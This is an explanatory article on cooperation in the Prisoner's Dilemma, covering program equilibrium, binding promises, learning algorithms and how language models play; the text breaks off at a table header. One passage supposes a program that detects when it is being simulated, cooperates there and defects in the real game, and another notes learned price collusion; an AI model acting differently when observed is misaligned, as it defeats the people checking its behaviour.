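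In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and five co-authors described programs that respond to what the other program will do, however its programmer wrote it. Their FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. The argument then goes as follows:

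1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If the statement were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both would cooperate. The statement would then be true.
3. The formal system can carry out step 2 itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

FairBot can't find a proof that a program that always defects will cooperate with it, so FairBot defects too. In the original argument, the programs could search through proofs of any length. Andrew Critch later extended the argument to programs with limited searches.

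Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no proofs. With a small fixed probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the resulting move. If ε were 0, two such programs would simulate each other for ever. With ε at 0.1, a game between programs A and B runs like this:

1. A cooperates immediately with a probability of 10%. Otherwise, it starts a simulation of B playing against A.
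2. The simulated B also has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise, it starts a simulation of A playing against B.
3. The simulations continue, one inside another, until one of the programs cooperates without looking. This takes ten runs on average, counting A's own.
4. The program that started the last simulation sees cooperation and copies it. The one before does the same, and so on back to A, which cooperates.
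5. B chooses its own move in the same way, and also cooperates.

If a player instead submits a program that always defects, A cooperates with it one time in ten and otherwise copies its defection, so the defector averages 1.4 points instead of 3. A program that defects only occasionally doesn't gain either. Each defection earns it 2 extra points against a cooperator, but A's simulation shows a defection just as often, and the program loses 3 points each time A copies one. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting as long as 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, so ε can be as high as a third. Generous tit for tat has the same limit when the game is almost certain to continue.

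| How the program responds to | An exact copy | A reworded copy | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Oesterheld's program, with ε at 0.1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates 10% of the time |

FairBot and Oesterheld's program each score 2 points less than they could against an unconditional cooperator. Barasz and his co-authors also designed a program that exploits unconditional cooperators but cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

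All of these results assume that the code a program reads is the code that will choose the other player's move. A player that could show one program and run another would show a cooperative one and defect. A program that could tell when it was being simulated could also cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game and get 5 points.

A folk theorem also applies to programs that read each other's code, and like the others, it allows unequal outcomes. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, because two programs that always defect are best replies to each other.

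### When each player makes its own promises

The contract in the single-round example bound both players or neither. Suppose instead that the column player alone makes a binding promise to pay 2.5 points if it defects, and that the row player promises nothing. The table is then:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Row player defects | 5, 0 | 3.5, −1.5 |

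The row player does better by defecting whatever the column player does, and the column player then cooperates to avoid the payment. The row player gets 5 points and the column player gets 0, less than the column player would have got if neither had promised anything. If one player makes this promise, the other does better by not making it.

Jackson and Wilkie, in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000; final version 2005), studied such one-sided promises in general. Before the game, each player can promise to pay the other any amounts, depending on either player's moves. The promises are public, free to make and fully binding. A donor who offers to match other people's gifts to a radio station makes this kind of promise. Jackson and Wilkie showed that when each player makes its own offers, the players often fail to reach an efficient outcome, meaning one that no alternative improves on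 for everyone. Many economists, following Ronald Coase, had expected players who could make binding deals at no cost to reach such an outcome.

Their test uses what they call the solo payoff, the most a player could get if only that player could make promises. They proved that two players can reach an outcome by fixed promises only if each gets at least its solo payoff. With the standard payoffs, the row player could offer the column player slightly more than 1 point to cooperate, while defecting itself. The column player would accept because mutual defection would give it only 1 point. The row player would keep almost 4 of its 5 points.

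Each player's solo payoff is therefore 4 points. Mutual cooperation fails the test because it produces only 6 points in total, less than the two solo payoffs combined (8). If T were 4 instead of 5, each solo payoff would be 3, and Jackson and Wilkie show that one-sided promises can then support mutual cooperation. In general, this requires R to be at least T + S − P. The order of the payoffs is the same in both games, so the order alone doesn't determine whether such promises will help.

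One-sided promises can even do harm. Jackson and Wilkie describe a game that has an efficient equilibrium until the players can make such promises. Each player then tries to change the game to its own advantage, and the efficient outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

They also describe two ways out. In one, the players first sign a joint contract that splits the total score evenly whatever they do. With the standard payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate, 2.5 if one defects and 1 if both do. These are the same payoffs as under the contract with F at 2.5. Each solo payoff is then 3, so neither player can gain by adding a promise of its own.

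The other way is to bring in a third party to hold deposits, even one with no move of its own in the game. With only two players, one can cancel the other's promise by promising to pay the money back. But if a player has promised the same amount to each of two others, either of them would have to pay back twice what it receives to cancel both promises. Jackson and Wilkie proved that three or more players can support any outcome at least as good for each of them as some equilibrium of the original game.

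The order in which players make their offers may also matter. Jackson and Wilkie argue that timing matters little as long as each player can respond to the other's offers. But *Alternate contracts for side payments* concludes that making offers in turn allows more of a certain type of efficiency than making them simultaneously.

### Threats and unequal bargains

A player can use the power to commit for threats as well as promises. Suppose the row player commits first, to cooperating with probability 0.4 if the column player commits to cooperating, and to defecting otherwise. The column player gets 1.2 points on average by accepting and at most 1 by refusing. If it cares only about its own score, it accepts, and the row player gets 4.2 on average.

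The extortionate strategies in the repeated game work best when they stay fixed and the partner adapts. A player who can commit can fix its strategy and show that it has done so, so both players want to commit first. If both make such a demand at the same moment, neither player makes the commitment that the other's device requires, and both get 1 point, as if they couldn't commit at all. Tewolde and colleagues note a related problem with contracts. Some kinds rule out wasteful equilibria but allow very unequal shares.

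People outside the game may also lose when the players keep their promises to each other. Jackson and Wilkie consider two firms that sell the same product to customers who buy from whichever is cheaper. If each firm makes a binding promise to pay its rival half of the monopoly profit if it undercuts the agreed price, they can keep charging the monopoly price, and their customers pay more. When firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, one-sided promises can't sustain a monopoly in the standard model, and Jackson and Wilkie call this failure good for society.

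### What a court can verify

A contract that penalises defection is of little use if the court can't tell who defected. Suppose the court identifies a defection with probability q, wrongly blames a cooperator with probability e, and imposes a penalty F on anyone it blames. Defecting then raises a player's expected penalty by (q − e)F, which has to be more than 2 points for cooperation to be dominant. If the court catches half of all defections and wrongly blames 5% of cooperators, F has to be above about 4.4 points.

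Wrong verdicts do less harm under compensation than under a fine. Two honest players sometimes have to compensate each other by mistake, but on average each receives as much as it gives. However, a player gains F points whenever the court blames its partner, so if the court has to rely on what the players say, each has a reason to accuse the other, even falsely.

Outcomes that nobody can verify are also a common explanation for why real contracts leave so much out. In their research on contracts and norms, Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider list this explanation alongside the cost of writing a contract and events that nobody foresaw.

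Sometimes an agreement doesn't need to describe moves at all. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* notes that specifying a contract for every joint action in every situation can be burdensome, and proposes agreements that only transfer rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could agree to give the other a fixed share of its score. With the standard payoffs, a player who defects on a cooperator would keep only part of its 5 points and get nothing back, so cooperation becomes dominant once the share is above 40%. If each gives away half, the payoffs are again those in the table with F at 2.5. The court then needs to know only the scores, although a player might be able to hide those too.

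### What people do when promises bind

In Andreoni and Varian (1999), *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, each player could offer, before the game, to pay the other for cooperating. In theory, this should lead to an efficient outcome. For example, if both players offer 2.5 points with the standard payoffs, the payments cancel out when both cooperate, and the payoff table is the same as under the contract. Andreoni and Varian found "an encouraging level of support" for this prediction, but also evidence that subjects' tastes for cooperation and fairness affected how they responded to the payments.

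This doesn't contradict Jackson and Wilkie, because Andreoni and Varian's subjects could pay only for the other player's cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie attribute earlier positive results to such limits on what players may offer. The payoffs also matter. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005), who studied the same kind of offer, say it leads to efficient outcomes in Prisoner's Dilemmas "with certain specifications of the payoffs".

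People also respond to parts of an agreement that nobody can enforce. Kessler and Leider (2012), in *Norms and Contracting*, let subjects make simple contracts before playing one of four games. In every game, the most effective contract included an unenforceable "handshake" agreement to choose the action best for the pair. They argue that a contract establishes a norm that people dislike departing from, whereas a purely self-interested player would ignore the handshake.

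A contract can also affect what people believe about each other after it ends. *Doing Away with Lawyers*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes an experiment on this by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan, published in 2002. They used a trust game instead of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The first player received $8 and could either keep it, leaving the second player with nothing, or pass it on, which tripled it to $24. The second player could then split the $24 equally or keep $20 and return $4.

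Subjects made this choice in four rounds. Some first players learned that the second player had chosen a binding contract and then, after two rounds, that the second player had rejected it. All of these first players passed the money on under the contract, but only about 40% did after the rejection. Among subjects who never had a contract, about 86% passed the money on at the start, and the rate did not fall in the third round.

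Malhotra and Murnighan argue that the first players attributed their partner's good behaviour to the contract, so they did not learn to trust the partner. This would be a sensible inference, because an effective contract makes honest partners and cheats behave alike, just as a player waiting for a chance to defect behaves like a loyal one.

But this explains only why trust didn't grow. A first player who had learned nothing from the first two rounds should have been as trusting as someone starting without a contract, and 86% of those passed the money on. The rejection itself may explain the fall to 40%. With a contract, the second player was sure of $12. Without one, at that 86% rate, a second player who planned to keep the $20 could expect $17.20, while one who planned to share could expect only $10.32. Rejecting the contract was therefore profitable mainly for cheats, so first players had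 good reason to be suspicious. The experiment would have isolated the contract's effect better if the experimenter had withdrawn it without giving either player a say.

Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* cites a growing number of other studies in which devices for enforcing cooperation undermined people's own motivation to cooperate. If so, enforcement can both hide and change how people would behave without it. The evidence on business contracts is mixed, however. Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger argued in 2002 that contracts can help a relationship by making clear what each side should do, which also gives the partners a chance to learn about each other.

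Cooperation under enforcement is weak evidence of how someone will behave once enforcement ends. A partner's conduct in matters the contract doesn't cover is better evidence, because cheating there would have brought no penalty. Malhotra and Murnighan recommend non-binding agreements for a similar reason, because a partner who keeps one has shown that they will keep an agreement no court would enforce.

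## How do learning algorithms and language models play it?

The players discussed so far either understood the game or were programmed by someone who did. A reinforcement learning algorithm starts without that understanding and learns by trying moves and gradually favouring those that have scored well. Harper and colleagues trained their tournament programs against a fixed collection of opponents, but when two learners play each other, both change at once. A language model's training text contains a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the model collects no points while playing and has only a written description of the payoffs.

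### Why two learners tend to end up defecting

Much of the research on learning in this game uses an algorithm called Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with one number for each move in each situation, such as defecting after both players cooperated. The number is its current estimate of the total score it can expect if it makes that move. After each round, the learner updates the number for the move it has just made:

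new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (points earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest round gets. The learner usually makes the move with the higher estimated value, but sometimes moves at random to keep testing the alternative.

Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites studied Q-learners in the repeated game in 1996. All of their learners found the best reply to tit for tat. With the standard payoffs and δ at 0.9, the correct estimates against tit for tat are:

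| Tit for tat's next move | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30.0 | 29.3 |
| Defect | 27.0 | 25.3 |

Against tit for tat, a learner always does better by cooperating, but when tit for tat is about to cooperate, the advantage is only 0.7 points, because tit for tat retaliates only once. The learner can detect this difference only when its estimates are accurate to about 2%, which it can achieve because tit for tat never changes.

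Cooperation is harder to learn when two Q-learners play each other. At first both move more or less at random, so cooperating earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3. Neither has learned to respond to the other's moves, so a player's move doesn't yet affect what its partner does next. Both therefore start to defect more often. A learner that then tries cooperating gets 0 points instead of 1, and its partner still doesn't cooperate in return. Neither gains by being the first to cooperate, even though both would gain from reciprocating.

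Sandholm and Crites found that learners did better against each other if they remembered more rounds and explored for longer, though all of them had difficulty. Learners in the repeated game therefore tend to defect against each other, but they don't always do so. Tewolde and colleagues conclude from the research on learning algorithms that the pressure to defect is much stronger in a single round, where defection is the dominant strategy.

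### Learning how the other player learns

Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), usually shortened to LOLA. Each player's strategy consists of five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. The method works as follows:

1. An ordinary learner calculates how a small change in each of its probabilities would affect its expected total. It then takes a small step in the direction that raises the total, treating its partner's strategy as fixed.
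2. A LOLA learner assumes that its partner is about to take a step of this kind. It predicts the step and tries to raise the score it will get after the partner has taken it.
3. The partner's step depends on what the partner gains by cooperating, and that depends on how the LOLA learner responds to cooperation. The LOLA learner can therefore influence the step by changing its own strategy.
4. This adds a term to the LOLA learner's calculation. The term multiplies what the learner gains when its partner cooperates more by the effect of the learner's own strategy on the partner's incentive to do so.

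For example, suppose the partner currently cooperates half the time, whatever happens, and δ is 0.9. The learner also cooperates half the time overall, but it can make its moves depend on the partner's last move. Let g be the learner's chance of cooperating after the partner cooperates minus its chance after the partner defects. Changing g doesn't affect the learner's score while the partner moves at random, so an ordinary learner has no reason to raise it.

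But g does affect the partner. Cooperating one extra time lowers the partner's score by 1.5 points on average in that round. It also raises the learner's chance of cooperating in the next round by g, which adds an average of 3.5g points to the partner's score, or 3.15g when weighted by δ. The partner's net gain from cooperating is therefore 3.15g − 1.5. The partner's next step is towards defection if g is below about 0.48 and towards cooperation if g is above it, as in tit for tat, where g is 1. Since the learner scores 3 or 4 points more in a round when the partner cooperates, a LOLA learner raises g.

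Foerster and colleagues reported that two LOLA learners usually arrived at tit for tat and cooperated, while two ordinary learners usually defected. A LOLA learner must know its partner's strategy and payoffs or estimate them from play, and its prediction of the partner's learning is useful only if the partner learns the way it assumes. The term LOLA adds to account for that learning does not favour a fair division, since extortionate strategies also give an adapting partner a reason to cooperate while taking most of the gain.

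### Learners and people in the same games

Kasberger and colleagues compared Q-learners with people in the same twelve games. The games used Dal Bó and Fréchette's payoffs, including their three values of R, with δ set at 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. They ran new laboratory sessions for combinations that nobody had yet tested with people.

With Kasberger and colleagues' main settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve games, significantly so in eight. The algorithms never cooperated when δ and R were low, while people sometimes did. When the researchers made the algorithms explore more, however, the algorithms cooperated more than people in games where both δ and R were very high. The comparison therefore depends partly on how much the programmer makes the algorithms explore, which experimenters can't control in people.

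People and algorithms also cooperated in different ways. Both used tit for tat, but people often used grim trigger, while the algorithms hardly ever did when the same two were paired throughout training. Some algorithms learned win-stay, lose-shift, which people rarely use. Others learned a previously undocumented rule that cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Kasberger and colleagues call it win-shift-lose-shift.

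Two players using this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, averaging 2 points a round with the standard payoffs. A player who always defected against it would alternate between 5 points and 1 point, averaging 3. Two learners can therefore settle on strategies that aren't best replies to each other, perhaps because they stop experimenting before they find the better reply. When the researchers changed the algorithms' partners within larger groups, this rule disappeared and grim trigger became common.

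In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), Schaefer looked for the point at which Q-learners start to cooperate by simulating a hundred games at each of 1,369 combinations of δ and the sucker's payoff. The study compares the results with the threshold at which cooperation becomes risk dominant, a threshold that also helps predict when people cooperate.

Economists study these learners mainly because firms use algorithms to set prices. Emilio Calvano and co-authors, and separately Timo Klein, found that Q-learners in simulated markets often learned to charge collusive prices. If one of them cut its price, average prices fell and then gradually rose again. Kasberger and colleagues point out that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma amounts to a pricing game with only two prices. Sellers who keep the price high are cooperating at the buyers' expense, so a high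 cooperation rate isn't good in itself.

### Language models as players

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue the text it is given. Researchers have it play by giving it a prompt with the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far, and asking for the next move. The points it scores in these studies don't train it, and it usually carries nothing over from one game to the next. Unlike a Q-learner, which is built to maximise its points, a language model may or may not act on the payoffs in its prompt.

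Two early studies reached different conclusions about how forgiving language models were. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Nicoló Fontana, Francesco Pierri and Luca Maria Aiello had GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3, released between 2022 and 2024, play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 cooperated more than people typically do and often forgave occasional defections, while Llama 3 was much less cooperative. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues used ten-round games and found that GPT-4 (2023) behaved like grim trigger, never cooperating again after its opponent defected once.

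Later researchers tried to find out a model's whole strategy. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, to describe complete strategies in words, which GPT-4o then turned into code. For each kind of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. With the basic prompt, neutral strategies from either model cooperated with each other almost all the time, while the aggressive ones cooperated with neutral ones in only 28% of rounds for GPT-4o and 18% for Claude. Their average scores per round were:

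| | Against aggressive strategies | Against neutral strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, aggressive | 1.81 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4o, neutral | 1.55 | 2.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, aggressive | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neutral | 1.47 | 2.98 |

Neutral and aggressive strategies each do best when they are common, as with tit for tat and tat for tit. Based on these scores, in a large population of only these two kinds, GPT-4o's neutral strategies would take over if they started at more than about 26%. Claude's would need only about 6%, because its aggressive strategies gained almost nothing by defecting. Both models seem to have been better at writing cooperative strategies than profitable aggressive ones, at least against these opponents.

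Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used a more direct method. They described the outcome of the previous round, asked the model for a single letter as its next move, and repeated each question 50 times. The prompt used the standard payoffs, called the moves L and R, and said that the interaction lasted "several rounds". Four of the five models always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50. After that, they cooperated at these rates:

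| Model and year of release | After mutual cooperation | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% |

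GPT-4o's answers match grim trigger, while Claude's match a strategy called Forgiver. A player who always defects against Forgiver alternates between getting 5 points and 1 point. The average is 3, the same as for mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so defecting is slightly better whenever the game might end. At δ = 0.9, always defecting is worth 31.1 points, compared with 30 for cooperating. Pal and colleagues found that all five strategies were equilibria in an endless game, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's remained equilibria when the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round.

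### How much the rate depends on the set-up

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros entered language models in evolutionary tournaments with the standard payoffs. Each main tournament began with two copies each of ten hand-written strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. After each of the first four phases, higher-scoring strategies received more copies. When each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, GPT-4o mini (2024) cooperated in 88% of its moves and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) in 85%. Both survived all five phases, but a program that guesses its partner's strategy and plays the best reply did better than either.

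Affonso (2026) found far lower cooperation rates for the same two models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which tested 25 models from seven developers. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit for tat and always defect, again with the standard payoffs. They knew that the game would last ten rounds. GPT-4o mini cooperated 50% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%.

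The two studies differ in the opponents, the wording and whether the models knew which round was last, so they can't show which of these differences lowered the cooperation rates. The opponents alone could have a large effect. Even a fixed strategy like tit for tat cooperates in every round against a copy of itself but in only one round out of ten against always defect.

Within his own set-up, Affonso found rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano (2025) to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). Anthropic's four larger models were all between 69% and 71.5%, and its two smaller ones were at 39% and 40%. Rates for the other two large developers moved in opposite directions from one generation to the next:

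| OpenAI's Mini models | Cooperation | Google's Flash models | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 50% | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (2025) | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 6% | Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 57% |

Affonso describes a 33-fold decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models, but that figure compares GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class of model. Between models sold as "mini", the decline is eightfold. The larger GPT-5.4 (2026) cooperated 48% of the time, so size probably matters as well as generation. The results still give good reason to test each new model instead of assuming it will play like the last one.

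In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared five small open models, released between 2023 and 2025, with earlier data from people. The games lasted 100 rounds and used the standard payoffs except that T was 4. People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners, a drop like the one Duffy and Ochs observed. The models mostly didn't follow this pattern. Gemma 7B cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones, Phi-mini-MoE cooperated less with a fixed partner (28%) than with changing ones (50%), and Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round.

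This is weak evidence about the models' strategies because Gao and Raffo ran no statistical tests and their prompt listed the cooperative move, blue, first. A model that always chose the first option would look like a perfect cooperator. Affonso avoided this problem by randomising the labels.

### When the models know the last round

Pal and colleagues also had their five models play each other for ten rounds. When the prompt said the game would last at least ten rounds, all of them cooperated throughout. When it said exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its games, while the other four still cooperated in every round.

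The newer models Affonso tested varied more. In his ten-round cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) and Opus 4.6 cooperated in at least 99% of first rounds and about 57% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro (2025) started at 87%, stayed above 54% through round nine and dropped to zero in round ten. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3% throughout.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, though he allows that they may just not be reasoning backward from the last round. But as Pal and colleagues point out, a player doesn't need backward induction to see that it should defect in the last round. If a model cooperates there, either it isn't trying to maximise its points or it has missed a simple step, and we can't tell which from its moves alone.

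Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's pattern to the model by Kreps and colleagues, in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it near the end. A simpler explanation may be that cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting is the best reply to tit for tat in a ten-round game. People in Embrey and colleagues' experiments learned to defect earlier because their partners were learning to do the same. A model that starts every game afresh can't learn this from earlier games, so it may keep cooperating until round ten.

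### Do models cooperate more when the game is likelier to continue?

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that models reason about how long the game is likely to last and that this reasoning affects their moves. Tewolde and colleagues found almost no effect when they varied δ, and cite Pal and colleagues for the same result. The studies tested different ranges of δ and different models, so they contradict each other less than these findings suggest.

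With the standard payoffs, grim trigger can sustain constant cooperation once δ reaches 1/2. Pal and colleagues tested δ at 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Llama used grim trigger at every value, and it was an equilibrium each time. Tewolde and colleagues tested 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for which the threshold is also 1/2. Their models averaged 1.86 points a round at 0.7 and 1.77 at 0.8, compared with 2 for constant cooperation. Cooperation was possible in equilibrium at every δ in both tests, so a model that cooperates equally often across these ranges isn't making a mistake.

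Payne and Alloui-Cros were the only ones of the three to test a value below the threshold. In one tournament, the chance that a match ended after each round was 75%, so δ was 0.25. The models cooperated at these rates:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | GPT-4o mini (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 81% | 85% | 88% |
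| 25% | 47% | 80% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | Not tested | Not tested | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating, and by the end its copies held 16 of the 24 places. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than before and had died out by the third phase.

GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate could have risen without a change in strategy. When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, about three in four moves are opening moves, compared with about one in ten when the chance is 10%. A player that always opens by cooperating and defects only in retaliation will therefore cooperate more often in short matches, because it has less time to retaliate. GPT-4o mini never defected first in that tournament. This can't explain Gemini's fall to 2%, which required a change in its opening move.

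The models' written reasons are weaker evidence than this change in play, because a model can mention how likely the match is to end without adjusting its move accordingly. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of the nearly 32,000 explanations. They report that 94% of Gemini's explanations and 76% of those from OpenAI's models referred to the length of the game. But in one explanation, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75% chance that the match would end and then chose to cooperate to build trust.

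Pal and colleagues also found more sensitivity to δ than the citation suggests. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama did not respond to δ, and GPT-4o changed erratically. But as the game became more likely to end, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less often in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 cooperated less often after a defection. In both studies, a Gemini 2.5 model adjusted in the expected direction and a model from the GPT-4o family did not, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from treating language models as one kind of player.

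Another difference is that Payne and Alloui-Cros had models explain each move, while Pal and colleagues allowed only a one-letter answer. Writing out reasons might help a model take δ into account, but GPT-4o mini explained its moves and still did not adjust to δ. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did adjust with one-letter answers, but both are designed to work through a problem before they respond.

The best evidence for insensitivity comes from *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025). Six models from 2024 and 2025 received the instructions from Dal Bó's experiment with people and played each other. T was 100, R was 65, P was 35 and S was 10, so constant cooperation became an equilibrium once δ reached about 0.54.

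| δ | People | Average of six models | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 33% | 31% | 3% | 100% | 62.5% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 48% | 23% | 100% | 65% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 38% | 37% | 13.5% | 99% | 66% | 4% | 1% |

People cooperated more as the value rose from 0.5 to 0.75, where theory gives players a new reason to cooperate, but the models' average cooperation rate didn't change. Individual models differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already cooperating every time, so its rate couldn't rise. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, both designed to reason at length, could have cooperated much more, but their rates barely rose. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated most at the middle value.

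The wording had a larger effect than the probability. A game with δ at 0 is the same as a fixed one-round game, yet the six models cooperated 33% of the time in the random-ending version and 16% in the fixed-length version. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 100% and 37.5%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language about the future prompted the models to cooperate even when there were no future rounds. Llama behaved similarly in Pal and colleagues' experiments. It was generous when the prompt said "several rounds", but switched to grim trigger when the prompt gave a probability, whatever its value.

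Researchers also have to check that the prompt tells the model how long the game can last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier account of one such experiment, which said that the final round was hidden but the game had a known upper limit of 15 rounds. In fact, the prompts never mentioned the limit. The models cooperated about 90% of the time through round 15, which would have departed strikingly from backward induction if they had known when the game would end.

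Some models therefore respond to a large change in δ, but nobody has shown that models generally respond gradually, as experienced people do. In a different game, where players give up points to help others, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports that most models cooperated more as δ rose from 0.1 to 0.99. None of these tests of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma used a model released after 2025, and Affonso's figures show how much play can change between model generations.

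Pal and colleagues also varied the payoffs, setting R at 10, S at 0, P at x and T at 10 + x, and raising x from 0 to 10. The lowest δ at which grim trigger sustains cooperation is then x/10, so raising x makes cooperation harder to sustain, just as lowering δ does. Most of the models became less cooperative as x rose, including GPT-4o, which had responded erratically to δ. Claude kept using Forgiver until x reached 10. If a model weighs future payoffs against present ones, the δ at which it starts to cooperate should rise with x. A better experiment could test this by varying both x and δ in one prompt and recording only first-round moves, so that differences in match length and in the partner's behaviour can't affect the result.

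## Does behaviour in the game predict behaviour under other incentives?

A cooperation rate from the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma would be more useful if it also predicted how the same player behaves when partners change, promises are binding or betrayal is rewarded. Transfer occurs when a behaviour carries over from one game to another with different rules or incentives. To test for it, researchers must have the same players play both games and check whether those who cooperate in one also cooperate in the other.

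### The same models under different rules

Tewolde and colleagues built their CoopEval benchmark for comparisons of this kind. They made six agents from five language models released in 2024 and 2025, using Gemini 3 Flash twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. They told every agent to maximise its own points and had the agents play four games with each other:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
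- A public goods game for three players. Contributing costs a player 1 point and gives all three players half a point each.
- A trust game. If the first player invests, the pair's total rises from 8 points to 20. The second player decides at the same time whether to share the 20 points equally or keep them all.
- The Traveler's Dilemma. Two players each name a price from 2 to 5, and both receive the lower one, except that the player who named it gets 2 points more and the other gets 2 points less. Each therefore wants to name a price just below the other's.

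The agents then played the same games under added rules. With repetition, they kept the same partners, faced an 80% chance of another round and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, they changed partners every round and saw each new partner's recent record. With mediators or contracts, they proposed designs, voted on them and played under the winning one.

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the points in each game so that players get 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, where these outcomes are worth 1 and 2 points, an average of 1.6 points would become 0.6. They also simulated selection for higher payoffs. Over 1,000 steps, agents that earned more than average became more common, although the agents themselves never changed.

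| Added rule | Average with all six agents equally common | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing the partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, also showing how the partner's earlier partners behaved | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The scale measures points rather than cooperative moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, the group's average is the same by either measure, because each act of cooperation adds a fixed amount to the total. But in the trust game, the pair averages 1 whenever the first player invests, even if the second player keeps all 20 points.

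An agent's cooperation with a fixed partner is a poor predictor of how it will treat a partner it meets only once. We should expect this of an agent that wants points, because pursuing the same goal under different incentives requires different moves. The agents' written reasons fit this interpretation. When they cooperated under the added rules, they most often cited their own payoff and equilibrium play.

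With no added rule, selection removed the agents that cooperated most and lowered everyone's score, but under the other rules it removed agents that disrupted cooperation. The simulation started with equal shares of all six agents, and a different starting mix might have led to a different outcome, as it can for tit for tat.

The rules alone don't predict the scores well either. Theory allows full cooperation under all of them, yet reputation achieved less than half as much as contracts. The individual agents' scores also changed places from one rule to another:

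| Agent | No added rule | Repetition | Reputation (partner's own record) | Mediators | Contracts |
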